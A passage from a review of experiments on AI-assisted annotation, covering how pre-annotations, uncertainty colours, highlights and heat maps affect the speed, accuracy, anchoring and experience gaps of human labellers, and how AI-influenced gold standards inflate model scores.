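F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which does not suit a task meant to protect bystanders. Xu and colleagues report that the high-recall AI also led people to higher recall than the high-precision AI did. Since the two groups' F1 scores were nearly equal, the high-recall group probably left more false boxes in place. Accepting more false boxes in exchange for higher recall makes sense for blurring faces, but less so for training a face detector, which could learn from the false boxes.

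### A gold standard made partly by the participants

The gain in F1 should be treated with some caution because Xu and colleagues built their gold standard partly from the participants' own submissions. Two of the three groups started from boxes drawn by the same detector. If some of those boxes entered the gold standard unchanged, they would raise the scores of the assisted annotators and of the AIs alone. A face that nobody marked might also be missing from the gold standard, and then it would not count as a miss for anyone.

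In Berzak and colleagues' grammar experiment, this kind of bias raised the programs' scores by roughly 2.5 points, about as much as suggestions raised F1 here. The comparison is loose, because their gold standard consisted entirely of edited output and the task was quite different. But the gain here is only two points, so bias in the gold standard could account for much of it.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored the same annotations against two standards. Fifty-one high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for signs of osteoarthritis, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. Assistance raised their accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent when scored against the public dataset labels used to train the AI. The researchers then asked a panel of one radiologist and two trainees to grade the images without seeing the original labels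 or the AI's answers.

The panel found 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy with assistance rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, which was not statistically significant. The evidence for a benefit can therefore depend on who made the gold standard. The original labels may not have exaggerated the benefit, however, because the second comparison used only about half the images, and the estimated effect was only modestly smaller. Assistance multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.16 instead of 1.23.

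This problem does not affect the time savings in the face study, because hours worked do not depend on the gold standard. The comparison between the two AIs is also fairly reliable, because both groups started from the same detector's output and any bias towards its boxes would have favoured both, though perhaps not equally. The weakest conclusion is that assisted labels were better than unaided ones. An independent team could test it by labelling a sample of the videos from scratch.

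### Veterans and novices

Veterans achieved higher recall with either AI than without one, but novices did so only with the high-recall AI. All of the participants, including the novices, were professional annotators. Marking faces requires no specialist knowledge, so the veterans' advantage probably lies in knowing where people tend to overlook faces and how to mark them efficiently.

A plausible explanation is that the high-precision AI marks the easy faces and misses the hard ones. A veteran can use the time saved to look for the rest, while a novice may assume that a frame with several correct boxes is finished. The high-recall AI marks many of the hard faces too, so a novice only has to judge whether each box contains a face. This fits Matzen and colleagues' finding that people catch false boxes more easily than missing ones.

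The veterans also worked more slowly than the novices, which could mean that they searched more thoroughly. *PEANUT* (2023) reports a similar pattern among people using a tool to mark objects that make sounds in video. With AI help, people who had annotated before took 6.26 seconds per frame, while newcomers took 4.35. The paper suggests that the experienced users were more sceptical of the AI and double-checked its work. But their accuracy did not differ significantly from the newcomers', so it is unclear whether the extra checking helped.

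Veterans improved significantly with the high-precision AI and novices did not, but as in the business-text study, we would have to compare the two gains directly to show that they differ. An even split would put 26 people in each of the three groups, so each group would have few veterans, few novices, or both. If the difference is real, the high-precision AI widened the gap in recall between veterans and novices. The high-recall AI helped both, so it may have left the gap unchanged.

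### After the suggestions were removed

In the second part of the study, everyone worked without AI. Novices who had used the high-precision AI became slower. Veterans who had used it had lower recall than those who had used the high-recall AI. Xu and colleagues interpret these results as a negative training effect, meaning that working with the high-precision AI had left people less prepared to work alone.

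Most people would slow down once the boxes were gone, so the novices' result alone is weak evidence about training. The veterans' result is better evidence because both groups in that comparison had lost their suggestions.

Lack of practice seems unlikely to explain a negative effect. People who receive finished boxes draw fewer of their own, but the high-precision AI left its users more faces to add by hand than the high-recall AI did. If lack of practice were the cause, the high-recall group's performance should have suffered more when the AI was removed.

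Complacency is another possible explanation, though the evidence for it is mixed. The high-precision AI's boxes were nearly always right, so its users may have stopped looking carefully, and the habit may have lasted. Fort and Sagot's annotators likewise said they had concentrated less with pre-annotations. But the veterans' recall rose with the high-precision AI in the first part of the study, so they had apparently kept looking for the faces it missed. Users also could not have trusted the boxes too much once the boxes were gone.

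The difference could instead reflect a benefit of the high-recall AI. It proposed small, blurred and half-turned faces, so its users saw many examples of what people overlook. In that case, users of the high-precision AI were not harmed but only learned less. Comparing both groups with veterans who had always worked unaided would help to separate these explanations. If the high-precision AI did harm, its former users should do worse than the unaided veterans, and if people learned from the high-recall AI, its former users should do better.

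The reported difference in recall was among veterans, although novices would seem to have the most to gain from learning by example. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of people labelling attempts at social influence, suggests a possible reason. It concludes that competence may grow during annotation, particularly among experts. A veteran who sees an unusual face marked may remember it as an exception to a rule that a novice is still learning.

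Chance is also a serious possibility. Three groups, two levels of experience and two outcomes (time and recall) give twelve pairwise comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, at least one would reach the usual significance threshold 46 percent of the time, unless the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The two effects also concern different outcomes for different people, and none of the explanations above predicts both.

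Studies outside annotation have found both good and bad lasting effects of using AI. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had learned cancer diagnosis with AI did better once it was taken away than people who had never had it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had chosen to use AI on logic puzzles later solved fewer per minute on their own than those who had not.

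### Marine animals in live video

The annotators marking faces could take as long as they needed, but Radeta, Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *Man and the Machine*, studied annotation that has to keep up with live video. Their task was modelled on that of observers on ships, who record the animals they see as an indicator of marine biodiversity and cannot rewind if they miss one.

Radeta and colleagues compared labelling with and without AI suggestions, using 34 annotators, some expert and some not. The annotators labelled whales, dolphins, seals, sea turtles and seabirds. The researchers collected 16 videos from dolphin-watching trips and 12 from YouTube, almost 58 minutes in all. They trained their own AI for the task, starting from 10,010 images.

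In 15 of the clips, three for each type of animal, the AI spotted the animals an average of 70.58 percent of the time, but its accuracy varied widely.

| Animal | Accuracy of the AI alone |
|---|---|
| Seabirds | 88.54% |
| Sea turtles | 87.87% |
| Seals | 68.04% |
| Whales | 59.69% |
| Dolphins | 48.75% |

Across all the videos, the human annotators recognised the animals better than the AI did, and experts matched or outperformed it. Non-experts gained the most from the AI's suggestions, which brought them close to the experts' level. In *AI making waves in marine data collection*, a 2024 news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, Petteri Nurmi, one of the researchers, says that the AI made amateurs' observations more accurate and had no effect on experts' observations. If so, the gap narrowed because the non-experts improved.

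Two of the researchers, both with long experience of marine species, made the gold standard independently of the participants' work. But they had also labelled the images used to train the AI, so it may have learned their labelling habits, such as how much of a whale must be visible before it counts. If the AI's suggestions passed on those habits, they would help non-experts score well even where another expert might have labelled the scene differently.

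Suggestions helped most when an animal was partly hidden or visible only briefly. Reaction time is one likely reason. If a dolphin is visible for two seconds and an annotator starts and stops the label 0.7 seconds late, the label misses the first 0.7 seconds and runs 0.7 seconds too long, so recall and precision are both 65 percent. With a turtle that is visible for a minute, the same delay leaves both at almost 99 percent. An AI that marks animals at once can therefore improve the dolphin's label much more than the turtle's.

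Suggestions could also make timing worse. Radeta and colleagues found that the hardest part of live annotation was marking when an animal appeared and disappeared, and that with AI help a label could run on after the animal had gone. In a follow-up with 51,963 images, however, the best AI models were trained on a combination of AI and expert labels. The researchers attribute this to the AI reducing the delay and overrun in the experts' labels. The AI may therefore have improved experts' timing while doing little to help them recognise animals.

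### Why experts gained from one AI and not the other

AI suggestions improved veteran face annotators' recall but apparently did not make marine experts more accurate. The first difference between the tasks is the knowledge they require. A suggestion can improve a label only if it is right where the person would have been wrong. People marking faces mostly err by overlooking one, which both veterans and novices can do. In marine video, a non-expert may spot an animal but not know what it is. The AI can supply the name, but an expert already knows it.

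How good the AI is relative to its users probably also matters. The face AIs scored only 1.1 and 3.6 points below the unaided annotators, and they could find faces that a tired person had missed. The marine AI reached less than 50 percent on dolphins, so experts had good reason to ignore it, though non-experts could still learn from it about turtles and seabirds.

Time pressure could have added to this. Someone watching live video can't stop to examine a doubtful box, as they could with a stored video. They have to accept or ignore the suggestion while looking for the next animal, much like the participants who had to track a target and evaluate alerts at the same time. Experts who trust their own judgment may ignore the suggestions. Non-experts have less to lose by following them, and they benefit most when a sighting is too brief for them to work out the answer themselves.

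The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. The marine study had 34 participants, divided between experts and non-experts, so a moderate benefit for experts could easily have gone undetected. Experts who already scored high without AI suggestions would have had little room to improve.

A further experiment could let marine experts pause and rewind the same videos, with and without AI suggestions, to test why the suggestions didn't help them. If suggestions helped only when the experts could pause, time pressure would be the better explanation. If suggestions still didn't help, it would be more likely that the experts already knew what the AI was suggesting.

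## Colour cues that show where the AI is unsure

In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether colour cues help reviewers decide which AI-drawn boxes to check more closely. They had 120 people correct an AI's boxes around cars, pedestrians and other road users, and half saw each box in a colour that showed how unsure the AI was of its position. The colours made the corrected boxes slightly more accurate and the work slightly faster. Similar cues in text have mostly failed to improve accuracy.

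### Sure of the label, wrong about the edge

An object detector gives a class for each object, such as "car", with a confidence score, and it also draws a box. Researchers score the box by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the proposed box shares with the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose a car fills a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the AI draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. Then

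shared area = 90 × 50 = 4,500

total area = 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,500 = 5,500

IoU = 4,500 / 5,500 = 0.82

The AI may be 99 percent confident that an object is a car, and be right, even when its box is misplaced, because the score covers what the object is, not where it ends. If a van hides the back half of a car, the visible bonnet is enough to identify it, but the position of the rear edge is a guess. Reviewers also notice a wrong label, such as a cyclist labelled as a tram, more easily than a box that is a few pixels off. On a distant car only 20 pixels wide, shifting the box sideways by two pixels lowers its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct box to 0.82.

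### The driving-image experiment

The detector in this experiment also estimated how far off each of a box's four edges was likely to be. The researchers calibrated these estimates, divided them by the size of the box and averaged the four into one number. The interface used that number to colour the whole border, from blue for certain to red for uncertain. A box with one very uncertain edge could therefore look the same as a box with four slightly uncertain ones.

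The participants were crowdworkers who needed no annotation experience but had to pass a practice test. Each corrected 15 street scenes from KITTI, a public dataset for research on self-driving cars. Five scenes were easy, five medium and five difficult, as measured by the AI's average uncertainty about their boxes. The class labels were fixed, so people could change only the boxes.

Three of the researchers made the gold standard by correcting the dataset's original labels, which had missed many distant or half-hidden cars. They added 430 boxes to the original 566 and removed 41.

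| | AI alone | Review without colours | Review with colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 86.9% | 88.28% | 88.98% |
| Seconds per image | – | 26.69 | 24.76 |

Ordinary review improved the AI's boxes by 1.4 points. Review with colours improved them by 2.1 points, about 50 percent more, and took 7.2 percent less time. The boxes still fell 11 points short of a perfect match.

In the next table, the effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

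| Images | Quality: effect size | Quality: p | Time saved: effect size | Time saved: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.14 | 0.227 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.002 | 0.28 | 0.064 |
| Difficult | 0.29 | 0.055 | 0.39 | 0.018 |

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues conclude that the benefits grow as images get more difficult. The time savings fit that conclusion, but quality improved most on images of medium difficulty. Perhaps some edges in the difficult images were as uncertain to people as to the AI. People can't see where a car ends behind a van, for example, however carefully they look. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty in Polygon Annotation* (2023), which examined how people outline objects, warns that reworking inherently uncertain regions costs money and may not improve them.

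### Where people spent their effort

The researchers also checked which of 10,574 boxes people had edited. Without colours, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the AI's uncertainty about a box lowered the odds that people would edit it by 36 percent. They mostly adjusted boxes that already fitted well. With colours, the same rise in uncertainty increased the odds of an edit by 33 percent.

People are drawn to tidy the box around a large, clear car because its edges are easy to see, while a small or half-hidden car is easy to pass over. This would explain the odd-looking pattern without colours. The pattern also suggests how colours could make people both faster and more accurate. With colours, they stopped adjusting boxes that needed no change and spent part of the time saved on boxes that did.

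People may trust blue boxes too much. Those who saw the colours edited the most certain boxes less often than the other group did, so a box that the AI had confidently misplaced was more likely to stay misplaced. The researchers recommend sometimes making reviewers check low-uncertainty boxes as well.

Colours also can't mark an object that has no box. The participants reviewed about 5.9 proposed boxes per image, while the gold standard has 9.8, which suggests that the detector missed roughly two objects in five. These misses did not affect the results, because the researchers scored only objects that the AI had boxed. In practice they would matter, since people found missing items the hardest errors to notice in the experiment by Matzen and colleagues.

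### How strong the evidence is

Like Neuberger and colleagues, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues used one-sided tests. The gain in quality remains significant in a two-sided analysis (p = 0.030), but the overall time saving does not (p = 0.086).

The gain in quality also shrinks from 0.70 to 0.40 points, and is no longer significant (p = 0.136), after adjusting for the initial quality of the AI's boxes. The group with colours probably got somewhat better boxes by chance, since each person saw a random selection of images. In a randomized experiment, this adjustment should barely change the estimate unless the groups started from different places. The researchers instead attribute the drop to colours adding little on easy images. On the medium and difficult images, the same adjustment reduces the gain from 0.87 to 0.55 points, which is still significant (p = 0.040). A benefit of about half a point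 on harder images is therefore a safer estimate than the headline figure.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the colours. The group that saw them also received extra training on what they meant and was told to pay particular attention to red boxes. A third group with randomly coloured boxes would show whether the AI's uncertainty mattered or whether any prompt to look harder would have worked as well.

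Nobody in the study drew boxes without AI help, so it can't establish the complementarity that the researchers report. The dataset's original labels scored only 84.7 percent, but they can't serve as the missing baseline because other people made them under different conditions. The study also didn't compare experienced annotators with beginners, so it provides no evidence about the experience gap.

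### An uncertainty map for oncologists

The closest parallel comes from cancer treatment, where doctors outline organs on scans before radiotherapy. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025), four experienced oncologists corrected an AI's outlines of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same outlines again, this time with a coloured map showing where ten versions of the AI disagreed.

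Three of the oncologists were 14 to 33 percent faster with the map. The fourth gave only an estimate of seven minutes per patient in both rounds. The oncologists made half as many edits as before in the regions of lowest uncertainty, much as the crowdworkers left blue boxes alone.

However, everyone worked without the map first, so practice could explain some of the time saved. The researchers also had no independent gold standard, so it is unclear whether the skipped edits were needed. As a group, the oncologists were less confident in their prostate outlines with the map. One of them was 14 percent faster with it but did not find it helpful. The oncologists' feedback also included a concern that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to make corrections outside the coloured area. If so, the map could widen the gap between novices and experts.

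### Highlights in text and code

Confidence displays have done worse in text. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) had 36 people correct automatic transcripts of German speech. A wavy red line marked words with low confidence scores from the speech recogniser. People removed about half the errors whether they saw no underlining, a little or a lot.

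The underlining was a poor guide to errors. In the researchers' tests of nine speech recognisers, about half of the flagged words were correct, and about half of the errors had no flag. This was a favourable test, because the researchers used the right answers to set the flagging threshold for each transcript. Words that a recogniser left out could not be flagged. A flagged word was still much more likely than average to be wrong, since only about 6 percent of all words in the participants' transcripts were errors. Participants had to correct the text as the audio played and could not replay it. They were already following every word, so the underlining saved them little searching, and the pace may have limited how much they could fix.

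A model can also be unsure for reasons unrelated to error. In code, many names would do equally well for a new variable, so any one name gets a low probability. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers faulty AI-written code and compared two kinds of highlights. One marked pieces of code the model had given a low probability, and the other marked pieces that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when fixing the same code.

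In one task, the code added an unwanted zero to every answer. The highlights based on earlier edits marked only that zero, while the probability-based ones marked correct words such as "if" and "return". On average, programmers took 8.61 minutes with the edit-based highlights, 9.58 with the probability-based ones and 9.28 with no highlights. Only the difference between the two kinds of highlights was clearly significant, and accuracy did not differ significantly. The edit-based highlights were close to an answer key, since they came from people who had already solved the same problems.

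Even highlights made by people may do little for professionals. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied translators who corrected machine translations into Italian and Dutch. Some saw highlights from software, some saw highlights wherever at least two of three other translators had made a change, and some saw none. No kind of highlight made the translators consistently faster, and overall quality differed little. The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, for example by reversing a sentence's meaning. Translators with highlights edited 16 to 20 percent more of these, though most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. With only three translators per condition in each language, differences between individuals could hide a moderate effect.

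In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) asked 1,337 crowdworkers to classify research abstracts and product reviews in which highlights marked supposedly relevant passages. Good highlights saved time on two of the three tasks but did not make workers significantly more accurate, and bad ones lowered accuracy. In one task, workers had an F1 of 0.72 without highlights. When only a third of the abstracts had useful highlights, F1 on those with misleading highlights was 0.18. Workers who saw no useful highlights had an F1 of 0.33 on abstracts with misleading ones, perhaps because they had learned to ignore the highlights.

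### Heat maps that show what the AI noticed

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger benefits from heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's judgment. In the study, 48 factory workers looked for defects in circuit boards and 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score for each image, and a random half also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of a person's accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and their accuracy on images without one.

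| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heat map | Radiology: score only | Radiology: with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Keep rate | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Correction rate | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heat map helped factory workers keep the AI's correct answers and overrule its wrong ones. On average, they scored slightly higher than the AI alone, which scored 95.6 percent. The map made radiologists agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They improved overall because the AI was usually right.

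A likely reason for the difference is that the factory workers also had a picture of a faultless board, so they could check any component the map marked against it. Radiologists had to judge for themselves whether a marked shadow was a lesion. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, similarly found that heat maps and confidence scores did not help student or qualified radiographers when the AI was wrong. The AI in that study was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations.

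Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers who had no experience of it. The heat map raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. The difference between the two gains is only about half its standard error, so there is no sign that the map narrowed or widened the experience gap.

### What a cue has to add

Knowing where to look saves a search when a reviewer has 25 seconds for a street scene and can't zoom in on every edge, or when a circuit board has many parts to inspect. A translator has to read every sentence anyway, so a highlight saves no reading and adds the work of deciding whether to believe it. Annotators in the business-text study learned little from the process diagram because it was drawn from their own labels, and a fact-checker can't tell from a confidence score for a whole answer which claim to check.

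A cue is therefore most useful when it points to a likely error that people would have overlooked but can recognise once they look. The experiment with programmers suggests basing such cues on what earlier reviewers had to correct, and annotation projects can record those corrections as they go. However, the cues would miss the kinds of errors that earlier reviewers missed, because those errors were never corrected.

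## Crowdworkers reviewing labels an AI has proposed

In two large experiments, crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, checked labels suggested by an AI. In one, 410 people looked for themes in conversations, a task on which reasonable people can disagree, and most came to agree with the AI's labels. In the other, 2,784 people checked figures that were either right or wrong. They caught most of the simple errors but missed most of the errors that required understanding the rules.

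### Looking for themes in conversations

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had annotators label 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about the Covid-19 pandemic and vaccination. Community workers had written a codebook defining 20 themes, such as mistrust of the vaccine or an employer's influence on a health decision. OpenAI's GPT-4 first proposed themes from this codebook, and annotators then ticked every theme that applied to an excerpt.

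One group worked unaided. A second saw GPT-4's suggestions as a line of text below the excerpt, a third saw the same line with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw the suggested themes highlighted among the answer options. Five people in each group labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

The suggestions saved no time. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt, compared with 66 for those who saw highlights and 78 for those who saw text. Some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which only the assisted groups had to answer. Even without that question, a large saving was unlikely, because ticking a box is quick and annotators with suggestions still have to read the excerpt and decide what it means.

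People who saw suggestions felt more confident and said they understood the task better. About 12 percent of answers to check questions were wrong, with no significant difference between people who saw suggestions and those who didn't. The check questions were easy, since almost everyone in an earlier trial had given the same answers, so this result shows only that people who saw suggestions were still paying basic attention.

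The suggestions had a strong effect on the labels. The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that annotators also chose.

| Annotators who chose the theme | Unaided | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions. Highlighting produced the largest share of unanimous decisions, at 38 percent. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference, so disclosure alone does not seem to protect against anchoring.

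A majority vote can magnify an influence that all the voters share. If five annotators decide independently and each has a 30 percent chance of applying a theme, at least three of them will apply it 16 percent of the time. If an AI suggestion raises each annotator's chance to 70 percent, at least three will apply it 84 percent of the time.

### How GPT-4's score rose without any change in GPT-4

Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels as a gold standard for GPT-4 itself. The calculation has three steps:

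1. GPT-4 labels the 200 excerpts once, and nobody changes these labels afterwards.
2. The majority labels of the unaided group serve as the gold standard. GPT-4's average F1 is 0.47.
3. The majority labels of the group that saw suggestions as text replace them. GPT-4's average F1 is now 0.79.

One theme, "Basing decisions on data", shows where the increase comes from. It covers speakers who mention data, research or evidence when deciding about vaccination. A majority of the unaided crowdworkers found it in 4 excerpts, and a majority of the assisted crowdworkers found it in 19. GPT-4's F1 for the theme rose from 0.36 to 0.81.

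F1 equals twice the number of matches, divided by the number of excerpts the model tagged plus the number tagged in the gold standard. Only one set of whole numbers gives both scores:

| "Basing decisions on data" | Unaided gold standard | Assisted gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts with the theme | 4 | 19 |
| Excerpts GPT-4 tagged | 18 | 18 |
| Matches | 4 | 15 |
| Precision | 0.22 | 0.83 |
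| Recall | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

Against the unaided labels, 14 of GPT-4's 18 tags were false alarms. Against the assisted labels, only three were, because people who saw the tags had mostly agreed with them. (The paper's appendix counts 12 GPT-4 tags for this theme, which can't produce these scores, so 18 is an inference.)

F1 often rose most where GPT-4 and unaided people had differed most. It rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for "Health Education & Support" but did not rise for discussion of life after the pandemic, where it was already 0.81. When the researchers repeated the test with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1, its F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

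### Whether the assisted labels are worse or better

The suggestions may not have made the labels worse, because the unaided labels are not clearly the right ones. In a preliminary trial, agreement among crowdworkers ranged from low to medium, depending on the theme. Anyone who has to consider 20 themes for each excerpt will overlook some, and a suggestion may remind them of one that fits. For example, if a speaker says, "I read about it for weeks before I got the shot," the definition of the research theme allows annotators to apply the label or not. Unaided annotators might not think of the remark as research, yet agree that it is once they see the label suggested.

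There is also reason for doubt, because GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other better (F1 of 0.62) than either model's matched the unaided annotators'. The two models may apply the themes similarly to each other but differently from most people. If so, assisted annotators were adopting the models' definitions as well as noticing more.

One way to separate these explanations is to score a model against labels that people made with help from a different model. If suggestions simply make labels more accurate, it shouldn't matter much which model supplied them. Berzak and colleagues made this comparison in a grammar experiment with two models. For each word, a model had to name the word it depends on and the relation between them, for instance that "dog" is the subject of "barked". One model scored 82.3 percent against labels that people had made from scratch, 84.4 percent against labels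 that people had made by editing the other model's output, and 89.2 percent against labels made by editing its own. So only about two points of its seven-point gain also appeared when the suggestions came from the other model.

Grammar has firmer rules than themes, and judges who did not know how the grammar labels were produced mostly preferred those made from scratch. Nobody has yet reported a similar blind comparison for the New York excerpts. The community workers who wrote the codebook would be good judges because they know what they meant by each theme.

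Even if the assisted labels turned out to be better, 0.79 would not be a fair measure of GPT-4's accuracy, because the score would also have risen if people had accepted poor suggestions. The 0.47 score isn't a reliable measure either, since it comes from comparing GPT-4 with crowdworkers who often disagreed among themselves.

The difference also matters to anyone using the labels to learn about the community. "Basing decisions on data" went from 2 percent of excerpts, the rarest of three personal motives for a health decision, to almost 10 percent, tied for second. A health department might reasonably put more effort into publishing data if it saw the higher figure.

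### Planted errors in emissions figures

The task in Beck and colleagues' experiment does have right answers. Participants checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each suggestion gave a year and a "scope", a category of emissions such as those from purchased electricity. The researchers presented the suggestions as an AI's but wrote them themselves so they could decide where to put the errors.

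The researchers used the first three suggestions to create a good or bad first impression and scored only the other seven. Of those seven, three were right and four were wrong.

| Error in the suggestion | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented figure | 82% |
| Figure for the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the task's rules | 31% |

People can catch a mistyped figure, or one from the wrong column, by comparing the suggestion with the table. But a figure in the expected place can still break the rules, for example by leaving out some of the company's factories. To catch that, people had to understand the rules, which were at the bottom of every screen, and notice that they applied.

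The same lack of knowledge led people to reject a correct suggestion. For BlackBerry's report, they had to know there are two ways to count emissions from electricity, and only 21 percent gave the right answer. Each of these percentages seems to come from one or two tables, so it partly reflects how confusing those tables were.

Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no unaided group. Without one, the experiment can't show whether the suggestions helped or whether the 31 percent reflects over-reliance.

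### Asking for the right figure

Half of the participants only had to say whether each suggestion was correct. The other half also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. As the researchers had predicted, this extra work led the second group to reject fewer suggestions, and they let more errors through. Yet their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent for the first group.

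Rejecting fewer suggestions reduces both the correction rate c and the number of overcorrections, so the keep rate k goes up. With three right suggestions and four wrong ones,

change in accuracy = 3/7 × (change in k) + 4/7 × (change in c)

If c fell by 3 points, for example, k would have to rise by about 9 points for accuracy to rise by 2. That is possible because people had been rejecting many correct suggestions, especially BlackBerry's. Having to supply a replacement may also have made some people reconsider, because someone who suspects a correct figure is wrong will look for a better one and may not find it.

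The gain in accuracy is doubtful, however, because it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they spent. The drop in corrections remained after this adjustment.

Whether to ask reviewers to replace the labels they reject depends on the purpose. If the aim is to find an AI's errors, the lower correction rate is a problem even if overall accuracy holds steady. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. Nobody would then have a reason to accept a doubtful figure just to avoid extra work.

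### Scepticism, bonuses and first impressions

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. More sceptical participants were more accurate. They caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity.

Whether sceptics make better reviewers depends on how often the AI is right. More than half of the scored suggestions in this experiment were wrong, which favours people who reject a lot. Suppose a sceptic catches 70 percent of errors and keeps 85 percent of correct suggestions, while an enthusiast catches 60 percent and keeps 92 percent. With the mix in this experiment, the sceptic would judge 76 percent of suggestions correctly and the enthusiast 74 percent. If the AI were right 90 percent of the time, the enthusiast would judge 89 percent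 correctly and the sceptic 84 percent. The sceptic would still find more of the AI's errors, which matters most when errors have serious consequences.

The other participants, who had not taken the survey, performed much like the people who viewed AI favourably. An ordinary group of crowdworkers may therefore leave more errors uncorrected than a group chosen to represent the public.

The researchers offered half of the participants an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, for being among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, or the chance of winning it too low. Even a larger bonus might not have helped with the hardest tables, because extra effort does little for someone who doesn't understand the rule in question.

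First impressions of the AI had no clear effect either. People whose first three suggestions were all wrong handled the next seven about as well as people whose first three were all right. They may have judged each figure on its merits. On average, they spent as long on right suggestions as on wrong ones, which suggests they checked both. Three items also gave them little time to learn to trust or distrust the AI, and everyone then saw the same mix of right and wrong suggestions. Matzen and colleagues found that people notice fewer errors when an AI is usually right, but this experiment did not test long runs of right suggestions.

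### Novices with very good suggestions

Suggestions that are nearly always right can greatly improve novices' labels. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Tilman Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021; Jacob Beck led the emissions experiment) studied 21 social science students who had received written guidelines but no training. The students decided whether tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned government measures against the pandemic, or had nothing to do with them.

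Seven students working unaided labelled 71 percent of the test tweets correctly. Another seven, who saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets, labelled 91 percent correctly. Agreement between annotators, measured with a multi-annotator version of kappa, rose from 0.48 to 0.78.

The model's suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97 percent of these tweets, but it was only 68 percent accurate on tweets the researchers had held back from training. This is probably because the test tweets came from the same 200 the model had learned from. The students scored 91 percent, less than if they had accepted every suggestion. The benefit could have been much smaller on new tweets, where the model was probably a little less accurate than an unaided student.

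The assisted students probably agreed with each other more because they saw the same suggestions. Students with no training are unlikely to have understood the tweets more consistently than the four experts who wrote the guidelines, and those experts' agreement was only 0.54, though this was measured on all 200 tweets rather than the 60 used for testing.

### Disagreement in ambiguous video

When a task has several reasonable answers, annotators may agree more because careless variation has been removed or because real differences of opinion have been suppressed. The pilot study by Gutiérrez and colleagues tried to distinguish these two effects. Its 18 annotators marked when events in surveillance-style videos began and ended, and whether each event was normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos with pre-annotations and five without.

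Average time fell by 23 percent, and average agreement between pairs of annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67 on a scale corrected for chance. Marking events on a timeline takes much longer than ticking a box, so pre-annotations can save more work here than in theme coding.

Most of this convergence was in timing. With pre-annotations, people's end times for the same event varied by 1.21 instead of 2.10, and their start times by 0.80 instead of 1.10. The variety of event labels hardly changed, people agreed only slightly more on what was abnormal, and they differed more in how many separate events they marked. The effect was much milder than in the New York experiment, where the suggestions changed which themes the majority chose.

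The annotators left only 24 percent of the AI's suggested segments unchanged and gave half of them a new label, but they never deleted one. This heavy editing does not rule out anchoring, because someone who moves the edges of a suggested event and renames it has still accepted that there was an event worth marking.

The finding that assistance left people just as close to the group's consensus is weaker than it looks, because each video's consensus came from all six of its annotators, including those who had seen pre-annotations. If the AI influenced their labels, it would have shifted the consensus too. An earlier version of the study presented the result as proof that pre-annotations don't change what the labels mean, but the 2026 version says the evidence can't establish this.

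### Judging before seeing the suggestion

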